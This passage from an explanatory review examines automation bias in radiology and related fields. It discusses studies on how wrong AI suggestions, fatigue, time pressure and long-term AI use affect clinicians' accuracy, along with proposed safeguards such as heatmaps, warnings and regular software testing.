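Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect readers of low-prevalence lists to become less sensitive and more specific, but they did not test this. The prediction for AI-cleared scans is mostly extrapolated from laboratory searches in which targets were much more common. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, most low-prevalence conditions had a prevalence between 2 and 5%, and few were below 1%.

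The size of any further effect depends on whether people respond to the difference between two prevalences or to their ratio. In the pooled experiments, the shift grew by 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference. The fall from 0.6% to 0.07% is about half a point, which on that trend would add only about 0.03 standard deviations. The formula for the best threshold uses the ratio instead, and gives a ninefold change. Evans and colleagues relied on the difference when they assumed that raising prevalence from 0.3% to 1% would not affect their readers. Nobody has compared radiologists at 0.6% and 0.07%.

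Experiments that tell people after every trial whether they were right may exaggerate the effect of rarity, because radiologists do not get that feedback after each scan. However, a screening reader can find out much sooner that a recalled woman was healthy than that a cleared woman had cancer, which might raise the reader's threshold for recall.

In the German screening study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI software had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. They may have searched the tagged examinations less thoroughly and missed more, but those examinations may also have been easier to read.

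Remedies are also mostly untested in radiology. Wolfe reports that most of the ones his group tried in the laboratory failed. An exception was a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback before a run in which targets were rare, and some evidence suggests that this helps airport screeners. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kunar's group reversed the usual shift by exaggerating how many cancers people had missed.

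A hospital could instead keep adding known cancers to the list, as Evans and colleagues did. In the invented example, adding about 48 would bring prevalence in the cleared list back to 0.6%. Evans and colleagues suggest doing this routinely as a quality check, which would also show how many cancers a reader misses. The added cancers would probably increase false alarms among the real patients, and any that the AI would have flagged would not test the reader on the kind the AI misses.

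Lång, who studies AI in mammography screening, may provide a more direct comparison. She said in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team is running the same software on the examinations of women in its control group, which radiologists read without AI. The team can then compare how radiologists perform on low-risk examinations with and without the AI's rating and check whether cancers that appeared between screening rounds were visible on the earlier images.

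## What wrong AI advice does to a radiologist's reading

Wrong AI advice can mislead a radiologist in two ways, both forms of automation bias. The software may mark a harmless spot, and the radiologist may accept the false alarm. It may also leave a tumour unmarked, and the radiologist may then miss it even though they would have found it alone. False alarms should be easier to resist, because the radiologist can inspect the marked spot and reject it. To catch a tumour the software missed, the radiologist has to search the whole image as thoroughly as they would without AI.

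The problem is older than deep learning. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of earlier detection software in which radiologists were more likely to miss abnormalities on mammograms when the software had missed them too. In another study, the software raised radiologists' sensitivity for easy cancers and lowered it for difficult ones, apparently because they relied on it most when they were unsure.

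### Wrong suggestions from a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the best-known experiment on newer software, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. This is the standard scale for breast images and runs from 1 (normal) to 5 (very probably cancer). Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists thought an AI had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

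Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the very experienced.

These figures exaggerate what would happen in a clinic. A radiologist who chose a neighbouring category counted as wrong, even if both categories would have led to the same next step for the patient. The errors also began just after ten correct suggestions in a row, which encouraged trust. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the experiment does not show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have misjudged without one.

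The high error rate is harder to interpret. Because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, the radiologists made far more AI-related errors than they would with good commercial software. But they also had more reason to be suspicious, so they may have followed each wrong suggestion less readily than a radiologist who sees one a month. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the studies of harm from relying on AI do not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

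### Cancers that commercial software missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes made by Lunit, a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the breast screening programme of the UK's National Health Service (NHS), with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammography cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the AI, which marked every region it gave a suspicion score of 10 or more out of 100.

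The researchers chose the cases so that the software would often be wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put marks on 14 of the 20 normal cases.

| Cases the AI got wrong | Measure (median of ten readers) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers it missed | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 normal cases it marked | Specificity | 21% | 39% |

A typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers without the AI but only five or six with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a p-value of 0.002 for this drop. With ten readers, the kind of test the researchers used can give a p-value that low only if all ten change in the same direction, so every reader probably found fewer of these cancers with the AI.

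The rise in specificity on normal cases is more surprising, because false marks should make readers more suspicious and so lower it. The scores attached to the marks may explain the rise. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers reported a false alarm without AI and two with it. The AI had placed three marks on it, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. A reader who is already worried about a spot may find a score of 35 out of 100 reassuring. The researchers counted even a mark with a score of 10 as a false positive, so the false positives were often much weaker warnings than an explicit statement that the woman has cancer.

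### What the order of the rounds could hide

In the second round, the readers flagged fewer of the cancers the AI had missed, but also fewer of the normal cases it had marked, so they may simply have raised their threshold for flagging any case. Under the standard model of detection, a change large enough to raise specificity from 21% to 39% would by itself lower sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%. Only the remaining 12 points of the drop would then be due to the AI's failure to mark those cancers. This is a rough calculation from medians, but it suggests that a higher threshold could account for more than half of the drop.

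The AI may have caused that change, for example by giving low scores to many doubtful spots. But all ten readers worked without AI first, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have been stricter in a second round even without the AI. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by having half of the readers start with the AI. Memory is an unlikely cause, because readers who remembered the cases should have found more cancers the second time.

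The small, enriched test set also limits the result. Two-thirds of the cases were cancers, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60, so the readers worked under very unusual conditions. The low p-value makes it likely that other readers would also do worse on these 14 cancers, but it is weaker evidence about other cancers. The AI left only six normal cases unmarked, so the study could hardly measure how readers respond when the AI correctly marks nothing. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) adds that the readers had little experience of using AI.

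### Less searching or a changed decision

Readers examining cancers the AI missed made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less with the AI and therefore did not detect the tumours.

The difference in eye movements is small, however. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases without AI marks. Over 25 seconds, the lower rate would reduce the number of fixations by less than one, which could hardly cause a reader to miss four or five cancers out of 14. Readers may instead have looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them, which would be an error of decision rather than search. The readers studied by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues did something similar when they withdrew suspicions they had already recorded.

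With the AI, readers in the Nottingham-led study made fewer fixations on the cancers it missed and shorter ones on the normal cases it falsely marked. The average fixation on those normal cases fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, and Hall quotes the researchers' interpretation that readers reviewed false-positive marks more quickly and superficially. AuntMinnie says the fixations shortened on the missed cancers, but this seems to be a mistake, because the researchers' abstract and Hall both report the change on the normal cases.

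Taib and colleagues advise software companies to concentrate on reducing AI misses, since readers may dismiss false alarms. A company can do this by lowering the score at which a mark appears, but that adds marks, and cases with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read. The advice also depends on readers being good at rejecting false marks, and less experienced radiologists may not be.

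### Why another eye-tracking study found an improvement

A year earlier, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had found in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* that AI made radiologists more accurate. Twelve breast screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without Transpara, a product from another company. With AI, their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, although neither change was statistically significant.

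With AI, the radiologists fixated on 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and looked at the tumour region for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. They did not reach that region any sooner, so the AI seems to have helped mainly by making them look longer at suspicious spots.

Gommers describes a similar response to the AI's scores in *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Low scores probably reassured the radiologists, so they moved faster through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a more careful second look. This is efficient when the scores are right, but if a woman with cancer gets a low score, it leads the radiologist to spend less effort on her mammogram.

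Both studies can be right because Gommers and colleagues' main figures are averages over all the cancers, including those the AI marked correctly, while the fall from 71% to 39% applies only to cancers the AI missed. Suppose AI raises a reader's sensitivity by ten points (a figure invented for illustration) on the cancers it marks and lowers it by 32 points on those it misses. The reader's average sensitivity would still rise if the AI marked enough of the cancers.

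| Share of cancers the AI misses | Gain on marked cancers | Loss on missed cancers | Overall change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 points | 3.2 points | +5.8 points |
| 24% | 7.6 points | 7.7 points | about 0 |
| 35%, as in Taib's test set | 6.5 points | 11.2 points | −4.7 points |

The first row is close to the 5.5-point rise that Gommers and colleagues observed. An average like this can hide a large loss on one cancer in ten. To detect that loss, researchers have to report results separately for the cancers that the AI missed.

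Gommers acknowledges that radiologists who rely too much on wrong AI advice could miss cancers, but she considers the risk relatively low because several studies have found that AI reads mammograms as well as radiologists do. That argument is incomplete because software can miss as many cancers as a radiologist but miss different ones, and the radiologist's own search matters most for those. The typical reader in Taib's study could find most of the AI's misses unaided.

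### False alarms on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested how radiologists respond to false alarms from AI. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels. On ten of the scans, the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, usually at a harmless loop or a widening where a small vessel branches off.

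The readers assessed every scan twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In each session they had AI for half of the scans, so practice was less likely to favour either condition than in Taib's study. They rated each artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The table shows each result first without AI and then with it. The first two columns of results count ratings of the false marks, 30 for each group of three readers.

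| Readers | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" | Follow-up MRI recommended | Sensitivity per aneurysm | Specificity per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 | 69% → 100% | 81% → 66% |
| Moderately experienced | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 | 97% → 97% | 70% → 79% |
| Very experienced | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 | 94% → 97% | 88% → 94% |

The inexperienced readers, residents with at most a year in brain imaging, became much less willing to rule out an aneurysm where the AI had marked one. Many still thought an aneurysm unlikely, but they recommended more than twice as many follow-up MRI scans. The AI also helped these readers most. Because they trusted it, they recommended extra scans but missed no real aneurysms, whereas they had missed about three in ten when reading alone.

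Each group had three readers, so the comparison by experience is imprecise, and one unusually cautious resident could have affected it substantially. But the result agrees with Dratsch's finding that inexperienced readers are the easiest to mislead. Experience may also explain why Taib's screening readers, most of whom had practiced for many years, coped well with false marks.

Kim and colleagues did not include any scans on which the AI missed an aneurysm. Many of their readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to find nearly every aneurysm, and worried little about any it might have missed. That assumption did no harm on these scans, but it would be dangerous with software that does miss aneurysms. The published sensitivity of aneurysm-detection software ranges from 67 to 100%.

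Radiologists may also act on a false alarm without believing it. Two readers said they would feel obliged to recommend follow-up for a spot the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because they feared legal consequences. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they learn of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it.

Most of the marks radiologists would judge in practice are false. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have an aneurysm and that the software has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. Among 10,000 patients, it would correctly flag 182 and falsely flag 1,617, so about 10% of flagged patients would have an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues report 11.3%, but that is the ratio of true flags to false ones. If inexperienced radiologists ordered another MRI for a third of the falsely flagged patients, they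 would order more than 500 unnecessary scans.

### Explanations that show where the AI "looked"

One proposed safeguard is to show radiologists the basis for an AI's suggestion so that they can recognise a bad one. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared two types of explanation with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The explanations were either local, with a box drawn around the suspicious area, or global, with similar images from earlier cases.

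| | AI advice correct | AI advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with local explanations | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Accuracy with global explanations | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Physicians made better use of correct advice when it came with a box, but with either type of explanation they were wrong about three-quarters of the time when the advice was incorrect. They also accepted or rejected the AI's advice faster when they saw a box, whether or not the advice was correct. A box makes a suggestion quicker to check, but it also draws attention away from the rest of the image. Both groups received an explanation, so the comparison does not show whether having one is better than having none.

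A study led by the Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane had a more encouraging result. Six radiologists read 200 mammography examinations alone, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the software's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category.

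When the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision, they followed altered recommendations in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct first answer in 33.9% of readings without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. The least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice most often and improved most with heatmaps. Even with heatmaps, the most experienced group followed about one in six altered recommendations.

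The order of the phases also makes this result doubtful. The radiologists always used the heatmaps last, on their third reading of the same examinations and after working with an unreliable AI. They may have become more careful or remembered some cases. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 corresponds to a fall from 36% to about 24%, which is smaller than the fall in the raw figures.

The way the researchers created the errors may have made the heatmaps unusually useful. The researchers altered the software's recommendation, but if the heatmap still came from the original analysis, it would have supported the correct answer, and a radiologist could have noticed the mismatch. When real software makes a mistake, the heatmap shows the features that led to it, and so may make the mistake look reasonable. Pesapane himself warns of this in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm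 reads too?*, writing that such a map indicates "where, not why".

### Heatmaps and warnings for 92 radiologists

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested explanations and warnings. They randomly assigned 92 radiologists to seven groups, who all rated the same 15 mammograms with a simulated AI. In the first three groups, one received no explanation, one saw a heatmap, and one saw a heatmap with a chart of the features behind the suggestion, such as the shape and density of a mass. The other four groups all saw the heatmap and the chart, but before starting, one watched a video on the strengths of medical AI, one watched a video on its weaknesses, one watched a video on both, and one watched no video.

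The radiologists scored each breast separately, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong. They chose the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference to their errors.

The experiment had about 13 radiologists per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from explanations or warnings. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand. Participants looked at the feature chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of the cases where they had one. More than half of the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 71% had never used AI or older detection software.

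The results suggest that radiologists resist false alarms better than false reassurance. Their ratings were too low 73% of the time when the AI suggested too low a category, and too high 58% of the time when it suggested too high a category. However, the four wrong suggestions of each kind were for different breasts, so the cases may have differed in difficulty.

A general warning can also do harm if it makes radiologists reject more of the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong. When participants in this experiment disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time, partly because most of the suggestions were correct, as they would be in a clinic. To be useful, a warning would have to help radiologists tell which suggestions are wrong.

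Training has not solved the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial outside radiology in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggests making users feel accountable for their decisions. None of the experiments described here varied accountability, so they cannot show whether it would have helped.

Pesapane argues that radiologists can feel tired but cannot feel their own automation bias. Residents' accounts in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* offer some support. Residents who changed a mammogram's category after seeing the AI's output gave varied reasons, including that it had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.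 A resident can become more confident in this way without looking at the image again.

### Counting errors that AI did not cause

Experiments often overstate automation bias because they count every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion, including mistakes readers might have made without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted answers this way. If 20% of residents would choose a particular wrong category without help and 50% choose it after the AI suggests it, the AI has changed the answers of about 30% of residents, but this method would count all 50%.

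Taib's and Kim's experiments avoid this problem because the same readers assessed the same cases with and without AI. The most useful next experiment would use real AI misses, as Taib's did, and alternate the conditions, as Kim's did. It would also include enough cases that the AI got right to show the gains as well as the losses. Its readers would need different levels of experience, because Kim's study suggests that experience protects against false alarms, but Taib's experienced readers still missed cancers that they had found without AI.

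The software can instead indicate when it is likely to be wrong. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system that estimates how reliable each AI reading is. The system was associated with a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of negative results were correct. Neither figure measures whether radiologists catch more of the AI's mistakes. If the software misses a cancer but rates its reading as reliable, the radiologist gets no warning, and the rating might make them less careful with that mammogram.

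Hospitals can also check the software without relying on radiologists to notice its errors. Hall quotes an editorial on Taib's study in which the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to good software may miss a change in its performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its software on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

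## AI assistance when the reader is tired, hurried or out of practice

A tired radiologist might rely more on AI, because checking its output takes effort. AI might also make up for fatigue by marking findings that a tired reader would miss. No published radiology study appears to measure both readers' fatigue and how far they follow AI advice. In 2019, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton listed the effect of AI on fatigue as a question for future research. The nearest evidence since then comes from pathology and colonoscopy.

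Both ideas could be true. The table shows invented sensitivities for a reader whose AI marks 90% of abnormal scans.

| | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, either kind of scan | 80% | 75% |
| With AI, scans it marks | 92% | 91% |
| With AI, scans it misses | 60% | 45% |
| With AI, all abnormal scans | 88.8% | 86.4% |

Overall, AI seems to compensate for fatigue, because it raises the tired reader's sensitivity by 11.4 points and the rested reader's by 8.8. When the AI misses a finding, however, sensitivity falls by 30 points for the tired reader and 20 for the rested reader.

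### Pathologists against the clock

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) studied time pressure rather than fatigue. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. The experts first worked without AI and then, two weeks later, repeated the task with an AI's estimate for each image. In each round, they had a time limit for half of the images.

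The experts were more accurate on average with the AI, which also reduced the harm that time pressure had done in the first round. But wrong AI advice sometimes led experts to change estimates they had previously got right. This happened at a rate of about 7%, compared with 6 to 11% in an earlier review of other medical fields. The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it did seem to make them more serious, because the experts relied more on the AI and their estimates ended up further from the truth.

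A longer analysis of the same experiment, by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, explains how researchers measure this kind of reliance. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

**(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. If the AI is wrong by 30 points and the expert's first estimate was correct, a weight of 0.4 produces an error of 12 points and a weight of 0.6 produces an error of 18. By increasing this weight, hurry can make errors larger without making them more common.

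In Rosbach's statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, but the expert's estimate still counted for slightly more. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

A hurried reader can be right to rely more on the AI. If the reader's and the AI's estimates have independent errors of the same typical size, the most accurate combination gives each a weight of 0.5. If hurry makes the reader's typical error 50% larger, the best weight for the AI rises to about 0.69. The reader will then be more accurate on average but further off when the AI is badly wrong.

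The experiment may also overstate the AI's influence, because the experts never made a second estimate without it. Readers often disagree with their own earlier judgments, so some experts would have changed a correct estimate to a wrong one even without the AI. An expert who ignored the AI might still move towards its estimate because both estimates were based on the same image.

Earlier studies disagree about how time pressure affects reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rice and colleagues (2008) in which people relied on automation more when time was short, and one by Rieger and Manzey (2022) in which they relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the effect varies with the task. One possible reason is that tasks differ in how long the advice takes to use compared with how long it takes to check. A radiologist sees a mark on an image at once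 but needs much longer to search the rest of the image, so time pressure would probably increase reliance on the AI. But if the AI's result is in a separate window, a hurried radiologist may not open it.

These results are hard to apply to tired radiologists. The radiologists in Hanna's study, who had no time limit, took longer over each X-ray after a night shift, while a hurried reader has to stop sooner. The task is also different, because a pathologist estimating a percentage can move part of the way towards the AI's figure, but a radiologist has to decide whether to report a spot. If greater reliance on the AI pushed doubtful findings below the threshold for reporting, the radiologist would miss more findings rather than make larger errors.

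### Colonoscopy late in the day

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and inspects its wall while slowly withdrawing the camera. The main measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous type of polyp. In some hospitals this rate falls as the day goes on, so several teams have studied whether AI prevents this.

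*Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 1,780 colonoscopies from two randomised trials in Wuhan and compared the early and late parts of each half-day. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract from Montreal, compared each doctor's first three procedures of the day with later ones. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures before and after noon at four Danish centres, which alternated between two weeks with AI and two weeks without.

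| Study | Without AI, early → late | With AI, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| Lu, all AI systems | 13.7% → 5.7% | 23.0% → 22.1% |
| Lu, polyp detection only | 13.7% → 5.7% | 25.3% → 14.7% |
| Huang | 39.4% → 40.9% | 49.9% → 39.9% |
| Lagström | 46.7% → 46.3% | 57.7% → 61.9% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that AI could overcome the late decline. (They write in the summary box that detection without AI was higher in late sessions, but in their data it was lower.) However, they combined two kinds of software. One marks polyps on the screen, as radiology software marks a nodule, and the other monitors how the doctor withdraws the camera, including the speed. For about 77% of the patients in the AI group, doctors used the monitoring software, alone or with polyp detection.

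With polyp detection alone, the rate still fell by more than ten points. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the group was small. After adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 1.97 times as high early as late, compared with 2.42 times without any AI. The two declines are too similar and too uncertain to show that marking polyps protected against fatigue. With the monitoring software alone, detection was about 20% both early and late. Perhaps the doctors had been rushing at the end of sessions and the monitor made them slow down.

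The pattern was the opposite in Montreal, where doctors without AI found as many adenomas late in the day as early, while those with AI lost their advantage after the first three procedures. Huang and colleagues suggest that the cause was alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to repeated warnings. They inferred this from the detection rates and did not report how doctors responded to individual alerts. In Denmark, detection without AI did not decline during the day, and AI helped both before and after noon.

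The smaller studies are largely inconclusive. In *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on the Adenoma Detection Rate throughout the Day* (2023), an analysis of 303 colonoscopies, detection declined over the day without AI but not with it. Yet the overall detection rate was 43% without AI and 39% with it. If the rate with AI was steady, doctors without AI must have found more adenomas early in the day, so this is weak evidence that AI offset doctors' fatigue. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis* covers only two doctors, whose detection rates rose with AI in both the morning and the afternoon, but the increases were not statistically significant. It recommends that future studies measure fatigue with independent tools instead of relying on the time of day.

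Whether polyp detection declines during the day is also uncertain. *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* notes that some hospitals have found fewer polyps later in the day or the procedure list and others have not. Case mix may explain some of the difference. In Lu's data, for example, fewer of the patients seen later had come for screening.

In both endoscopy and radiology, a person searches for something easy to overlook while software marks suspicious spots. But a radiologist's images already exist, and the AI can analyse all of them. An endoscopist creates the images by moving the camera, so if a tired doctor fails to look behind a fold, the software cannot mark a polyp there. A polyp may also be on screen only for a moment, while a lung nodule stays in the image. Endoscopists found adenomas in about half of the Danish patients, so they get far more practice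 at finding something than screening radiologists do.

### Extra work and lost rest

AI could affect fatigue indirectly by changing how much work a radiologist has. It seems to save time mainly on easy examinations. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* describes a hospital that switched the display of AI results on and off by month while 11 radiologists read chest X-rays as usual. They read normal X-rays faster with the AI, but their reading times for abnormal ones did not differ significantly.

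False alarms may slow radiologists down. In a teleradiology study of 61,704 head CT scans, radiologists took longer to read scans that the AI had wrongly flagged. They probably spent some of the extra time ruling out the supposed finding, but software may also raise false alarms on complicated scans, which take longer anyway. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, add that some radiologists now explain in the report why they disagree with the AI, which takes more time.

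Parikh and Lexa also describe a systematic review of 48 studies on AI and efficiency in medical imaging. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time reported a saving, but the reviewers found no significant effect when they pooled comparable results from 12 studies in three meta-analyses. More than half of the 48 studies had declared or potential conflicts of interest.

Evidence conflicts on how AI use relates to burnout, a state of exhaustion, cynicism and reduced effectiveness caused by chronic stress at work. Parikh and Lexa discuss two surveys from China. Liu and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists and found burnout in 40.9% of those who used AI and 38.6% of those who did not. Burnout was more common among those who used AI more, and more common still if they had heavy workloads or low acceptance of AI. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, found less burnout among radiologists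 who had used AI for longer.

Neither survey shows that AI caused the difference. Overworked departments may be more likely to buy AI, which would make its users look more burned out. Radiologists who disliked AI or were exhausted may have stopped using it or left, which would make long-term users look healthier. *Between automation and alienation* (Can and Nawabi, 2026) cites Fang's survey for a link between frequent AI use and more burnout, but the result it describes matches Liu's.

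Can and Nawabi argue that AI may remove "restorative low-load intervals", leaving radiologists with uninterrupted difficult work, and that watching the software for errors adds to the burden. Parikh and Lexa likewise worry about radiologists who read only complex scans all day. They add that normal examinations remind radiologists what normal anatomy looks like.

In a hypothetical 80-minute session, a radiologist reads 40 normal X-rays at 30 seconds each and 20 difficult ones at three minutes each. If software clears the normal ones, the radiologist saves 20 minutes. If the department fills that time with more difficult X-rays, the radiologist reads about 27 difficult ones in the same 80 minutes, with no easy ones in between.

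However, researchers have not shown that easy scans are restful. A long run of them could be monotonous, though English screening readers read up to 200 mostly normal mammograms without a clear loss of sensitivity. A hospital could test whether easy scans are restful by giving radiologists lists with and without them, matching the total reading time, and comparing accuracy on a common set of scans at the end. If AI makes the work more intense, Can and Nawabi recommend protected breaks, workload caps or sharing tasks differently.

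### Detecting fatigue from eye movements

If software could tell when a radiologist was tired, a department could offer a break or send the next scans to someone else. Pershin and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of fatigue in radiologists' gaze. Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, report that those radiologists scanned images less systematically and covered less of them as mental fatigue accumulated. Al-Refai and colleagues suggest that AI could ease the strain of searching, but the gaze findings do not show whether it would.

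A warning system would need to predict misses as well as tiredness, but the longer blinks in the tomosynthesis study did not predict misses. The signs of tiredness also vary between studies. Hanna's radiologists, for example, made more fixations after a night shift, not fewer.

AI would complicate the measurement further. The rested radiologists in Gommers's experiment looked at a smaller part of the breast when they had AI, and they became more accurate. A monitor that treated a smaller search area as a sign of fatigue could raise a false alarm whenever the AI was on. Its developers would have to record tired and rested readers with and without AI. Those recordings would also help show whether tired readers search less when the AI has marked nothing.

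### Unaided skill after months with AI

Radiologists who use AI every day may get less practice at finding abnormalities without it. If their unaided skill declined, they would be less able to find what the AI misses, even when rested. In his review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez found direct evidence of such a decline in only one study, which was on colonoscopy.

In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres had performed without AI. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

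The doctors used AI for some patients and not for others, so they may have become used to waiting for its marks. But the study was not randomised, so the patients could have differed between the two periods, or detection could have changed for another reason, such as the season. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. According to HMP Global Learning Network, Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure "might reduce" unaided detection.

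A later Norwegian trial did not find a loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
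|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Among the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76–1.12), so a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret because they were still gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and because three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

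Another difference between the studies is that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But three years of practice could have improved the doctors' skills regardless of AI and masked some harm from it.

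Radiology departments could study deskilling more easily than endoscopy units, because many radiologists can read the same stored images. A department could test how well its radiologists read without AI before it installs the software, and again at intervals after they start using it, with new images of similar difficulty each time. Giving the same tests to colleagues who had not yet started using AI would show how much of any change was due to ordinary practice.

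## How much a human check adds to an AI reading

A radiologist who reviews an AI's output may catch a cancer that the AI missed, but may also dismiss one that it found. If the radiologist makes the final decision on every case, the chance of missing a cancer is:

**P(AI misses) × P(human misses, given an AI miss) + P(AI flags) × P(human dismisses, given a flag)**

Each probability refers to patients who have cancer. The first product covers cancers that neither the AI nor the radiologist finds, and the second covers cancers that the AI flags and the radiologist rejects.

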